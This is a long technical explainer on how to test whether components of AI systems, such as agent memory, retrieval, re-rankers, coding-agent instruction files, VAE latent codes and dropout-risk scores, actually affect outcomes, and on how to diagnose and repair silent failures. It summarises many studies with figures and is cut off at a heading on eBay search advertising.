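Unlike latent reasoning steps, an agent's memory can hold facts that are no longer in the model's input, such as the result of a test the agent ran hours ago, so it is more likely to affect outcomes. Some recent tests of agent memory found large effects. Others found records that the system wrote but never used, and gains that may have come from something other than the memory.

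### How an agent's memory works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. During a long task the context fills up, and the software around the model deletes or shortens the older text. An external memory preserves information in four steps:

1. *Write.* The agent or a separate program decides what to record.
2. *Store.* A database or a folder of files keeps the records.
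3. *Retrieve.* A search picks a few records and adds them to the context.
4. *Read.* The model uses the retrieved text, or doesn't, when it chooses what to do next.

The usual health metrics cover the first three steps. They include the number of records stored, the share of searches that return a record (retrieval hits), and the share of time the database is available (uptime). They can all look perfect even when the records have no effect on the model's output.

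Recall tests ask an agent about what it stored. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a size limit on its notes scored 76% on recall when it regularly rewrote them, and 14% when it didn't. This doesn't show that rewriting the notes helps the agent complete more tasks.

### A coding agent's notes

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to keep notes in ordinary files. The tasks covered online shopping, software repair, research questions and building machine-learning models. At certain points the software cleared the agent's context, and the agent could continue only from its files.

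To test the notes, the researchers paused runs just after the first reset and continued each one from the same state in three ways: with the agent's own notes, with blank files, and with notes of similar length from another task of the same kind. Blank files lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points, and swapped notes by 11.5. Both changes lowered success in all four kinds of task.

The content effect, which comes from having the right notes, is therefore 11.5 points, and the presence effect is the remaining 2.6. By contrast, in the robot-memory tests by Luo, Xie and colleagues, swapping in a different fact changed outcomes about as often as swapping in the same fact.

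Blank files lowered scores most on shopping tasks, by 29.4 points. Swapped notes lowered scores by at most 16.7 points on any task, with the largest drop on research questions, so shopping scores must have been at least 12.7 points higher with another shopper's notes than with blank files. Those notes may have included general hints about how the shop works.

These figures apply only to runs that reached a reset with some notes saved. About 65% of test runs reached a reset, so the average benefit over all tasks is probably smaller.

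The researchers also tested whether the agent needed more than one file. It always had a short continuation file and could create others. When they blocked the other files after training, shopping success fell from 97.1% to zero because the agent kept trying to write them. A model trained from the start with only the continuation file learned to put everything there. It averaged 41.8% across the four kinds of task, compared with 54.4% for the full system. The extra files were useful, but much less so than the drop in shopping success suggests.

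How much an agent used its memory was a poor guide to whether it succeeded. The agent reached a reset in 94 of the 128 software-repair tests. It wrote its continuation file and read it back in all 94, but still failed 82 of them. Mem0, a widely used memory system, carried out 2,778 memory operations over 512 tasks with an untrained model. Average success was 19.7%, compared with 17.4% for the same model using plain files.

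The researchers trained another copy of the model with six dedicated memory tools, which it tried to use in only 53 of 261,941 training responses. Its success rate at software repair still rose from 10.9% to 26.6%, the same as for the agent with files. It tried the tools too rarely for them to explain that gain, which probably came from practice at repairing software. Comparing either agent with the untrained model would therefore overstate how much its notes or memory tools contributed.

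### Robot memory, task by task

*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a memory to an existing robot-control system and tested it on 16 simulated tasks. The memory stores specific kinds of fact, such as which container covers an object, how many repetitions the robot has completed, or a route from a demonstration. The researchers removed one kind at a time and compared 800 episodes with the same 800 run with the full memory. They specified in advance which tasks needed each kind.

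| Memory removed | Tasks that need it | Change in success on those tasks (points) | Change on the other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | 2 | −68.0 | −3.4 |
| Count of repetitions | 1 | −62.0 | −1.2 |
| Which container hides an object, tracked live | 2 | −53.0 | +0.9 |
| Objects and order shown in a demonstration | 3 | −44.7 | −0.9 |
| Which container hides an object, from a demonstration | 2 | −28.0 | −2.1 |

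These results are a clear pass. If the removals had simply disrupted the software, scores on the other tasks should have fallen too, but they changed only slightly, within the range of ordinary variation. In a separate check, two equivalent versions of the system differed on 11.9% of individual outcomes but by only 0.42 points on average. Each removal was tested with a single random seed, but that is very unlikely to explain drops of 28 to 68 points.

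In two tasks, the system wrote notes about the demonstration in 92% to 96% of episodes but never read them, and removing them changed nothing. The same kind of note was useful in the tasks with hidden objects.

Normally, fixed rules retrieve a record only when the robot's next step depends on it. When a language model instead decided at every step whether to retrieve records, success fell from 67.4% to 55.5%. Of the 800 episodes, 123 got worse and 28 got better. In three counting tasks, the number of object records read rose from zero to between 29 and 37 per episode, while success fell by 6 to 38 points. In the worst affected of these tasks, remembered positions had replaced what the robot could currently see. Someone monitoring only retrieval hits would have seen memory being used more and missed the drop in success.

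### Memory or extra help?

Information can also lose its influence while it is still in the context. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *behavioral state decay*. For example, an agent may note a requirement early on and violate it later while fixing something unrelated. The paper's remedy is a second model that keeps notes and, at each step, either sends the agent a reminder or does nothing.

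With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks. However, much of the average gain could come from the stronger model's advice rather than from the notes. In ablations on the customer-service tasks, the full system scored 61.2%, while a version without the notes, in which Opus advised Sonnet from recent messages alone, scored 60.8%. When Opus was also the agent, the full system gained only 2.4 and 2.5 points on the two benchmarks.

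The notes may have mattered more for airline customers, where success was 78% with the notes, 62% with advice alone and 68% with neither. But with only 50 airline tasks, the gap between 78% and 62% is eight tasks. Mem0 brought no improvement on these tasks. The choice of second model also matters. In another experiment, using an untrained 27-billion-parameter model in that role slightly lowered the agent's average reward, from 0.709 to 0.693.

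*COUNTERMEM* (2026) controls better for extra computation. Its memory of past corrections raised average success by 8.2 to 20.4 points in four combinations of agent and language model. Giving the agent several attempts and keeping the best one used more tokens during the tasks (8.2 to 10.0 million, compared with 2.9 to 4.8 million with the memory) but scored lower in every combination. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from extra computation alone.

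The effect of a memory can also change as it grows, so a memory that passes an early test may need to be tested again later. In the same study, the benefit of a rival memory system rose and then fell as the agent gained experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better when they could keep records of individual episodes than when they had to condense them repeatedly.

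### A re-ranker whose gains shrank

Memory systems often search for records similar to the request in wording or meaning. Similar records aren't always useful, so some developers add a *re-ranker*, a model that reorders the results. *Counterfactual Ablation for Memory-Utility Evaluation* (2026) describes an attempt to train a re-ranker on direct evidence of usefulness, with the main decisions registered in advance.

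The training labels came from *per-memory ablation*: remove each retrieved memory in turn, answer the question again, and record the change:

usefulness of a memory = correctness with all retrieved memories − correctness without that one

A re-ranker with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on these labels, beat ordinary similarity search by 8, 7, 4 and 5 points on four datasets when each system retrieved five memories. Further checks made this much less impressive:

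- Confidence intervals from paired comparisons left only two of the four gains statistically significant.
- BM25, a standard keyword search that needs no training, beat the re-ranker by 13 to 22 points on three of the four datasets.
- The re-ranker failed to distinguish useful memories from useless ones on a held-out sample. It always gave a positive score to a memory identical to the question, so it may have learned mainly to recognise similarity.

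On a separate benchmark, the re-ranker scored 17.0%, far below a published result of 45.85%. It still beat similarity search by 13 points with the same prompt, so it had an effect there. The study shows that a weak baseline made the re-ranker look competitive, not that the re-ranker was inert. The study also gives little reason to think the model learned to judge usefulness.

The labels also undervalue redundant memories. *HiMPO* (2026) uses a similar measure to train agents to write notes, and benefits from this effect. It compares the probability of the right answer given the new notes with the probability given the previous ones, so a note that only repeats text still in the context scores near zero.

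### Memories that are never retrieved

Per-memory ablation works only for memories that the search retrieves. If the search never picks a memory, deleting it doesn't change the context, so the measured effect is zero whether the memory is worthless or exactly what the agent needed.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this as a product. For a given question,

value of storing a memory = probability of retrieving it × effect once retrieved

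Suppose a memory would raise an agent's success rate by 40 points whenever the search finds it. If the search finds it only 10% of the time, the memory adds 4 points on average. If the search never finds it, the memory adds nothing, and ordinary logs can't be used to measure the 40-point gain it could have provided.

Memory searches often miss records that an agent needs. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversation histories, the search never retrieved 61 of the 113 memories needed to answer the questions (54%). On LoCoMo, another conversation benchmark, it missed 67% of the 359 needed memories. Retrieving more records doesn't easily solve the problem. In a test of Mem0, where the average store held 291 memories, the search had to retrieve 138 at a time to recover half of the missed ones.

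#### Randomising retrieval

Behnam and Wang's solution is to reserve a few places in the context for randomly chosen memories. Suppose the context has room for six. The search fills four places as usual, and the other two go to memories from a chosen pool. Over T rounds, every memory in the pool gets nearly the same number of random appearances, n. For a memory that the search never picks, the estimated effect is

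Û = (1/n) Σ Y_t over rounds with the memory − (1/(T − n)) Σ Y_t over rounds without it

where Y_t is the outcome in round t. This is just the difference between two averages. The general formula weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability of its condition, but the weights cancel here because the design fixes n in advance. Random assignment means that easy questions are no more likely to fall in one group than in the other, so the estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is

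√(σ₁²/n + σ₀²/(T − n))

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without the memory.

With 90 rounds, two random places and a pool of 32, each memory appears five or six times. If answers are right about half the time, both standard deviations are about 0.5, and the standard error with n = 6 is about 0.21. For any one memory, an effect smaller than about 40 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The method is more useful for finding patterns across many memories, or with many more rounds.

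Behnam and Wang compared random retrieval with randomly deleting memories from the store. They measured how often each method gave a needed memory a higher estimate than an unneeded one, where 0.5 is chance. Random deletion scored 0.54 and random retrieval scored 0.66. The two methods did equally well on memories that the search nearly always retrieved, so the improvement came from memories that the search usually missed.

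Several problems remain:

- *Choosing the pool.* The researchers deliberately included the memories they knew were relevant. Three practical selection rules found almost none of them.
- *Memories that work together.* On LongMemEval, correctness stayed near 0.2 until the model had every memory it needed, and then rose to 0.73. Showing one memory at random may have no effect if another is still missing.
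- *Predicting future value.* Estimates for a specific question were much better (0.78), but they didn't transfer to new questions. On LoCoMo, most needed memories were relevant to only one question in 30. Behnam and Wang therefore don't claim that their method can decide what to delete.

A developer can also skip the search and give the memory directly to the model. *ConMem* (2026) does this before storing a memory, comparing the model's responses with and without it on three invented requests. One request needs the memory, one is unrelated to it, and in the third, circumstances have changed so that relying on it would be risky. This avoids the retrieval problem, but the result depends on how well the invented requests match future ones.

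### Do models ignore retrieved documents?

Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 more often show models following retrieved text, sometimes too readily, than ignoring it.

The clearest evidence comes from questions that a model can't answer from its training. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used questions about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without documents, two models scored close to the minimum rating, and every version with retrieval did far better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that on health questions, one helpful document clearly improved answers, and deliberately misleading documents gave the worst results.

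*Search From the Start* (2026) tested the effect of retrieved passages' content by changing facts in them, for example giving Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. Both true and false passages shifted the preferences of a search-trained model more than those of comparison models. Developers can make similar edits to check whether a system uses its documents, even when the model can answer correctly without them and removing them would change nothing.

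*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that retrieved text had too much influence on a model told to answer only from the passages provided. Given true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages. Even with normal retrieval, it scored about six points lower than with no retrieval. The version without passages needed a different instruction, so the six-point difference reflects both the change in instruction and the absence of passages.

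### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project works. A language model often writes this file. The file isn't a trained component, but it reaches the agent in the same way as a retrieved memory.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones. With context files written by language models, average success was 0.5 points lower on the established tasks and 2 points lower on the new ones. With files written by the projects' own developers, available only for the new tasks, it was 2.4 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

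The agents followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may reflect differences between projects, but agents also ran more tests and searched more files when the same project had an instruction file. Overviews of the code, a common part of instruction files, did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

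In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two agents on up to 17 tasks each, three times per condition. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri's equivalence tests put the effect below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but most tasks were so easy or so hard that the agent always passed or always failed. Khatri calculated that the experiment would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

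To explain the null result, Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests. The failures generally came from mistakes in design or implementation, not from missing facts that the file could have supplied. In 36 further runs on two of these tasks, adding the file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

Instruction files may still save time. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner with the file. This result comes from only a few tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, so it needs a new test. Developers who keep a file for this reason would need to measure time and cost, as well as the number of tasks solved, to see whether it helps.

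## Finding the cause and repairing it

When tests show that a component makes no difference, the next step is to find where its influence stops. A component affects an outcome through a chain of five links, which an evaluator can test in order.

| Link | Test | Typical finding if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The component produces an output | Log its outputs in the running system, counting errors and default values separately | The code never calls the component, or an error handler supplies a default |
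| The output varies with the input | Compare outputs for many different inputs | The outputs are nearly identical |
| The output reaches the reader | Insert a distinctive value and look for it in what the reader receives | Other code cuts it out, a search never retrieves it, or the reader uses an old cached copy |
| The reader responds | Swap in the output from another case and compare the reader's internal state or probabilities | The reader gets the information elsewhere, or never learned to use this source |
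| The decision changes | Compare outcomes on cases that need the component | The response is too small to change the choice, or a later step overrides it |

In Lowe's signalling game, the first three links held and the fourth mostly failed. In the robot that wrote notes about a demonstration but never read them, the third link failed.

Evaluators can often shorten the search by giving the reader a correct output by hand. If outcomes improve, the fault is in the first three links. If outcomes don't improve on cases that need the information, the fault is in the last two. In the Tetris-like task, correct latent steps raised accuracy from 33% to 86%, so the main problem was producing good steps. On ordinary photographs, correct steps barely helped, which suggested the fault was in the reader. Several links can be broken at once, so the tests are worth repeating after each repair.

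### Wiring faults

The easiest causes to fix are mistakes in the code that connects the parts, such as a faulty loss mask. Developers train language-model agents on recordings that mix the agent's own words with web pages and tool results, and use a loss mask to mark the tokens to learn from with 1 and the rest with 0. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure with Qwen3.5 models, whose conversation template lacks the markers that TRL, a widely used training library, needs to find the agent's words. Some versions of TRL then stop with an error, but others return a mask of all zeros, so the loss covers no tokens. Verma reports that the run continues and the loss can look plausible, but the model learns nothing useful.

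The repair is a two-line change to the template. Verma also recommends checking before training that the mask is as long as the text, that it contains at least one 1, and that it marks tool results with 0 and tool calls with 1. The last check matters because a mask can contain many 1s in the wrong places. An agent that trains on tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool, even as the loss falls smoothly.

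Code can also record a failure as if it were an ordinary measurement. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images, where 0 means certainly real and 1 means certainly AI-generated. When a detector couldn't read an image, its code returned 0.0, which the system treated as a confident judgement that the image was real. On Apple computers, a compiler fault made one detector return "not a number" for every image, which invalidated three of the five scores. The system treated those three as missing, based its verdict on the other two, and presented it as a consensus of all five. The same document got a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

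Singh and colleagues list eleven silent defects, and in nine of them the code represented a failure as a normal-looking value. They recommend giving failures a separate data type that can't be mistaken for a score, and running a fixed test input whenever a detector loads. The system also needs a rule for handling missing scores. When four scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real image, the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated, because the model that combines the scores had never been trained on missing ones. Requiring scores from at least two different kinds of detector would have prevented this without retraining. All of this comes from one team's code, so we can't infer from it how common such defects are.

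A component may also never learn because the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, doesn't have that component's current weights. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, traced one case to a user who created the optimizer before wrapping the model for training on several processors. The wrapper built a new set of weights, the optimizer kept the old ones, and the model stopped learning. Developers would probably notice that, but if the optimizer lacked only one component's weights, the rest of the model could still learn and the loss could still fall.

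### Automated checks

Jiang and colleagues wrote TrainCheck, a program that finds such errors during training. It infers rules from training programs known to work, such as "an update step changes the weights" or "copies of this weight on different processors stay equal", and checks a new run against them. They reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 within one training iteration. Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning altogether.

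One of the 18 errors had affected the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. A bug limited the gradients of some small layers on only one processor, so copies of those layers that should have stayed identical drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the problem.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) offers a quicker set of 18 checks that run on a single batch of data before training, typically in about a second. They test whether outputs differ between examples, whether every input influences the output, whether the optimizer includes every trainable weight, and whether each weight changes after an update. The checks caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys inserted into 191 models of kinds not used in developing the tool. But only 3 of 28 real bugs from a programming forum, and 3 of the 18 in TrainCheck's public collection, were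 of a kind that testing before training could catch. The tool also found some published models that ignored their attention mask, the input that marks which tokens to disregard.

These checks take little enough compute to run on every component, but they only test whether influence is possible, so a useless component can pass them all. The receivers in the signalling game would probably have passed, because they had sizeable weights on the message inputs.

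Some errors go unnoticed because the code runs consistently but computes the wrong formula. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in TRL, where a correction used a ratio averaged over the whole sequence instead of each token's own ratio. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed it, but also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it, so it seems that checking those ratios would have exposed the error.

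Evaluators should also test the version of a system that users will get. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) went through 1,168 closed reports about the Keras library and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one, a model scored 100% after training but 50% after the user saved and reloaded it.

### Easier routes and starved gradients

If the component is connected correctly, the cause may be what training rewards. Training does little to make a model use a component's output when the model can get the same information more easily elsewhere. For example, latent steps may describe part of an image that the model already has. Developers can block the easier route during training, such as by hiding that part of the image. This is only worth doing if the easier route will sometimes be unavailable in real use, or if the component supplies the information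 with less computation.

A component with unique information can also lose out to a part that learns faster. This is called *gradient starvation*. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions by adding a score t from the text to a score w from the image, where both count in favour of the right answer. The loss is log(1 + e^−(t + w)), and the gradient that trains w has size

1 / (1 + e^(t + w))

Before the image pathway has learned anything, w = 0. If the text provides no evidence either (t = 0), the gradient is 0.5. If the text already leads the model to assign 98% probability to the correct answer (t = 4), the gradient is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. But if the text strongly favors the wrong answer (t = −4), the gradient is 0.98. Starvation is therefore worst when the text is nearly always right, and adding examples where it is wrong should help.

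Ahmed and colleagues suspect that this happens in vision-language models. It is hard to confirm from gradients alone, because gradients also shrink when a component has learned its task. A better test is to retrain with the faster-learning part frozen or weakened at first, then check whether replacing the component's output changes more outcomes than before.

Starvation can lead to collapse. When the reader doesn't use a component's outputs, training doesn't reward useful variation in them. If the outputs then hardly vary, the reader can't learn anything from them.

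### Posterior collapse

Researchers have studied this trap most closely in variational autoencoders. These models have an encoder, which turns an example x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over a short code z, and a decoder, which tries to reproduce x from a code drawn from that distribution. To generate something new, the user draws a code from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, and runs the decoder. Training maximises

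ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term of the variational autoencoder's objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes codes whose distribution differs from the prior. In *posterior collapse*, the encoder outputs the prior for every example, so the penalty is zero and the code is random noise that the decoder ignores.

A strong enough decoder can ignore the code. A typical text decoder predicts each word from the previous ones, so it can model sentences well without any code. Using the code lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the KL penalty it adds.

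That can't be the full explanation, because training often collapses even when a better solution exists that uses the code. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, looked at how training gets there, using another form of the same objective:

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here p(z | x) is the distribution of codes that would fit x, given the current decoder. At the start of training, codes and examples are unrelated. In an experiment on artificial data, the decoder began to associate codes with examples, but the encoder still gave every example nearly the same code. The second term penalises this mismatch, and the decoder went back to ignoring the code.

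#### Measuring it

Collapse is unusual among silent failures because it shows up in local metrics. If the KL term is zero for every example, the encoder's output is always the same and can't carry information. Researchers also count *active units*, the dimensions of the code whose average value varies between examples (He and colleagues require a variance above 0.01).

A large KL term is less informative. If the encoder gives every example a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the KL term is 3²/2 = 4.5 even though the code carries no information about the example. The mutual information between code and example corrects for this by subtracting the KL divergence between the average code distribution and the prior, so it would be zero here.

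These metrics work better than the share of memory slots in use because the objective penalizes information in the code. If the decoder doesn't use that information, it adds to the penalty without any benefit, so further training should remove it. Training for most memories and routers has no such penalty.

#### Remedies

He and colleagues compared remedies on a set of texts from Yahoo, with codes of 32 dimensions. Lower loss is better.

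| Method | Loss | KL | Mutual information | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text decoder alone, no code | 328.0 | – | – | – |
| Standard training | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL weight rises gradually to 1 | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| KL weight fixed at 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| Extra encoder training | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
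| Extra encoder training and rising KL weight | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15.0 |

Gradually raising the KL weight, a popular remedy, failed completely here. Keeping the weight low throughout training did get the model to use the code, but at a weight of 0.2 the model had the most active units and the worst loss in the table.

Based on their diagnosis, He and colleagues propose updating the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update early in training, then returning to normal training once the mutual information stops rising. This took two to four times as long as standard training. It prevented collapse by itself, but the model beat the plain decoder only when they also raised the KL weight gradually. The best and worst losses in the table differ by less than 2%, so someone watching the loss alone could easily have missed the collapse.

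*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proved that collapse can occur even with a weak, linear decoder, if the model assumes too much random noise in its data. If the assumed noise variance is larger than the variance that a dimension of the code could explain, the model treats that variation as noise and the dimension stays unused. In deeper networks trained on handwritten digits, fixing the noise variance at 10 left 90% of dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1.

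More collapse didn't always mean a worse model. The best result came from a model that learned its noise level during training, even though 48% of its dimensions had collapsed. Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context*, found something similar in models with several layers of codes. Going from 490 to 1,225 code units improved the loss from 79.6 to 77.9, although the share of active units fell from 38% to 34%. Unused units in such a model may be harmless spare capacity. Kuzina and Tomczak's remedy replaces the top code with a fixed, compressed version of the input, which can't collapse. They report that the model made better use of its other codes without generating worse images.

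### Training a model to notice a missing image

Ahmed and colleagues tried to repair vision-language models that answer questions about images they haven't received. One cause is that the loss hardly penalises ignoring the image. The other is that the training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the models never learn how to respond to them.

The first stage of their method trains the projection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its correct image among five candidates. The second stage trains small add-ons to the language model on four versions of each question: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image of a different kind. The add-ons are trained to make the model decline to answer the last three.

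They tested 15 trained versions of 10 models on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered 45.0% to 88.2% of the questions with blank or wrong images as if the image supported the question. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. A language model judged the responses, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overestimated these rates.

Training also made the models refuse more questions about valid images. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different random seeds, the rate of these false refusals rose from 0.026 to between 0.035 and 0.250. Seeds with fewer unsupported answers had more false refusals. The lowest rate of unsupported answers, 0.029, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that refused 44% of valid questions and whose accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.359. Developers can adjust this balance after training. Reducing one Qwen version's tendency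 to refuse cut its false refusals from 0.292 to 0.100 on a development set, but raised its unsupported answers from about 0.06 to 0.10.

#### Which part did the work

Ahmed and colleagues retrained only the second stage on different sets of examples to find out which examples mattered. The table shows the rate of unsupported answers on 500 development questions.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | False refusals |
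|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Correct images only | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| Correct and blank | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.264 |
| All four versions | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions to decline | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 |

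The blank and wrong images clearly fixed the problem. Ordinary training on correct images made it much worse, and teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images didn't fix it. Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

The first stage contributed little. Used alone, it raised unsupported answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.450 to 0.726, and adding it before the second stage didn't change that model's result. The researchers didn't test the second stage alone on the other models.

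They also tried a contrast that follows their theory more closely. It scores each candidate image v by how much it raises the probability of the right answer a to question q, compared with a blank image:

A(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank)

Training then raises exp A(correct image) as a share of the sum of exp A(v) over all candidate images. The blank term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the ratio. This objective rewards the model for distinguishing between images but doesn't teach it what to do without an image, and unsupported answers stayed near their original level.

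The repaired models detect unsuitable images much better, but they may not read suitable images any better. Accuracy on suitable images was 0.457 to 0.526 across the four Qwen versions, compared with 0.470 originally, and the method did not clearly improve results on HallusionBench, a separate test of whether answers depend on the image. The repair would help a hospital catch failed uploads, but the hospital would need something else to read scans more accurately.

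### Remove, repair, keep or retest

The developer can remove the component if the confidence interval for its effect lies within the equivalence margin, both on ordinary cases and on cases designed to need it, and if removing it together with its likely substitutes also reveals no effect. The evaluator should then test the reduced system itself. Some systems need an output of the usual kind even when its content is irrelevant, as Monet did on one benchmark. For these systems, a fixed value may be enough and would require almost no computation, or the developer can retrain the system without the component.

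*Repair* makes sense if a working version of the component would be worth having. Supplying correct outputs by hand gives a rough idea of the possible gain, although the part of the system that reads them may need retraining before it can benefit. After the repair, the evaluator should repeat the original outcome test on new cases and check for new problems, such as false refusals. The comparison system should get the same extra training without the component, because extra training alone can improve results. Better local metrics aren't enough to show that the repair worked, since the autoencoder with 20 active units had the worst loss.

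*Keeping it as a standby* makes sense if it is redundant now but would take over when another part fails. To confirm this, a test should show that when the main part is disabled, outcomes hold up with the standby and get worse without it. The two parts should also be unlikely to fail together. Three of the five scores in Singh and colleagues' system came from versions of a single detector that shared a preprocessing step, so when that step failed, all three went missing. A standby can break without affecting ordinary results, so someone has to repeat the test regularly.

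*Retesting* is appropriate if the interval is too wide, the positive control failed, or the sample had few cases where the component could matter. The evaluator should first change whatever made the original test uninformative and calculate how many cases the new one needs. A new model, data source or prompt format is also a reason to retest, because it can make a dormant component useful or a useful one redundant. Until the results are in, a safeguard that uses little compute should usually stay on, since wrongly removing it could do far more harm than running it for a few more weeks.

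## Accurate predictions that do not change outcomes

Many organisations use a trained model to tell staff who needs attention, such as a student who might drop out or a patient who might deteriorate. A prediction improves the outcome only if someone acts on it, the action works, and nobody would have taken it without the prediction. Suppose a model flags 1,000 students, schools give extra help to 300 of them, and the help raises a student's chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. If 200 of the 300 would have got the same help without the flag, the model adds only about 10 graduates, however accurate it is.

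### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System for the state's public schools. The system used more than 40 facts about each student and their school to estimate the student's probability of graduating on time, then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time.

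The system ranked students well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80, which means that if we randomly pick one student who graduated and one who didn't, the system gives the graduate the better score 80% of the time.

These figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone. High-risk students were already less likely to graduate, so comparing them with low-risk students can't show the label's effect. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off.

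The system labelled students high risk if their estimated probability of graduating was below about 0.755. A student at 0.754 and a student at 0.756 are practically alike, but only the first gets the high-risk label and the priority that goes with it. If the label helps, students just below the cut-off should graduate more often than students just above it. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, using only students within 0.01 of the cut-off, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They did the same at the cut-off between low and moderate risk.

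| Change in label | Students near the cut-off | Effect on graduation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the system may have raised graduation rates by a few points, but they can't rule out that it had no effect. The study therefore doesn't prove a silent failure. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

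The design also measures only the effect of a label on students near a cut-off. If schools helped moderate-risk and high-risk students equally, the first row would show no effect even if the system as a whole was useful.

It is hard to say where the scores' influence might have stopped. About two thirds of districts logged in to see the scores each year, and the analysis covers only those districts. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk students. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools in other Midwestern states. After a year, the trial found a small reduction in chronic absence but no effect on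 suspensions or low grades.

Individual scores may also add little to what schools already know. The researchers trained a second model using only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the equally large group picked by a model that also used facts about individual students. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by the same five percentage points for any student who isn't almost certain to graduate, helping either group would produce the same number of extra graduates. Nobody has tested this strong assumption in a trial. Targeting by school would also miss struggling students in successful districts.

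The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it explored other data tools.

### eBay's search advertising

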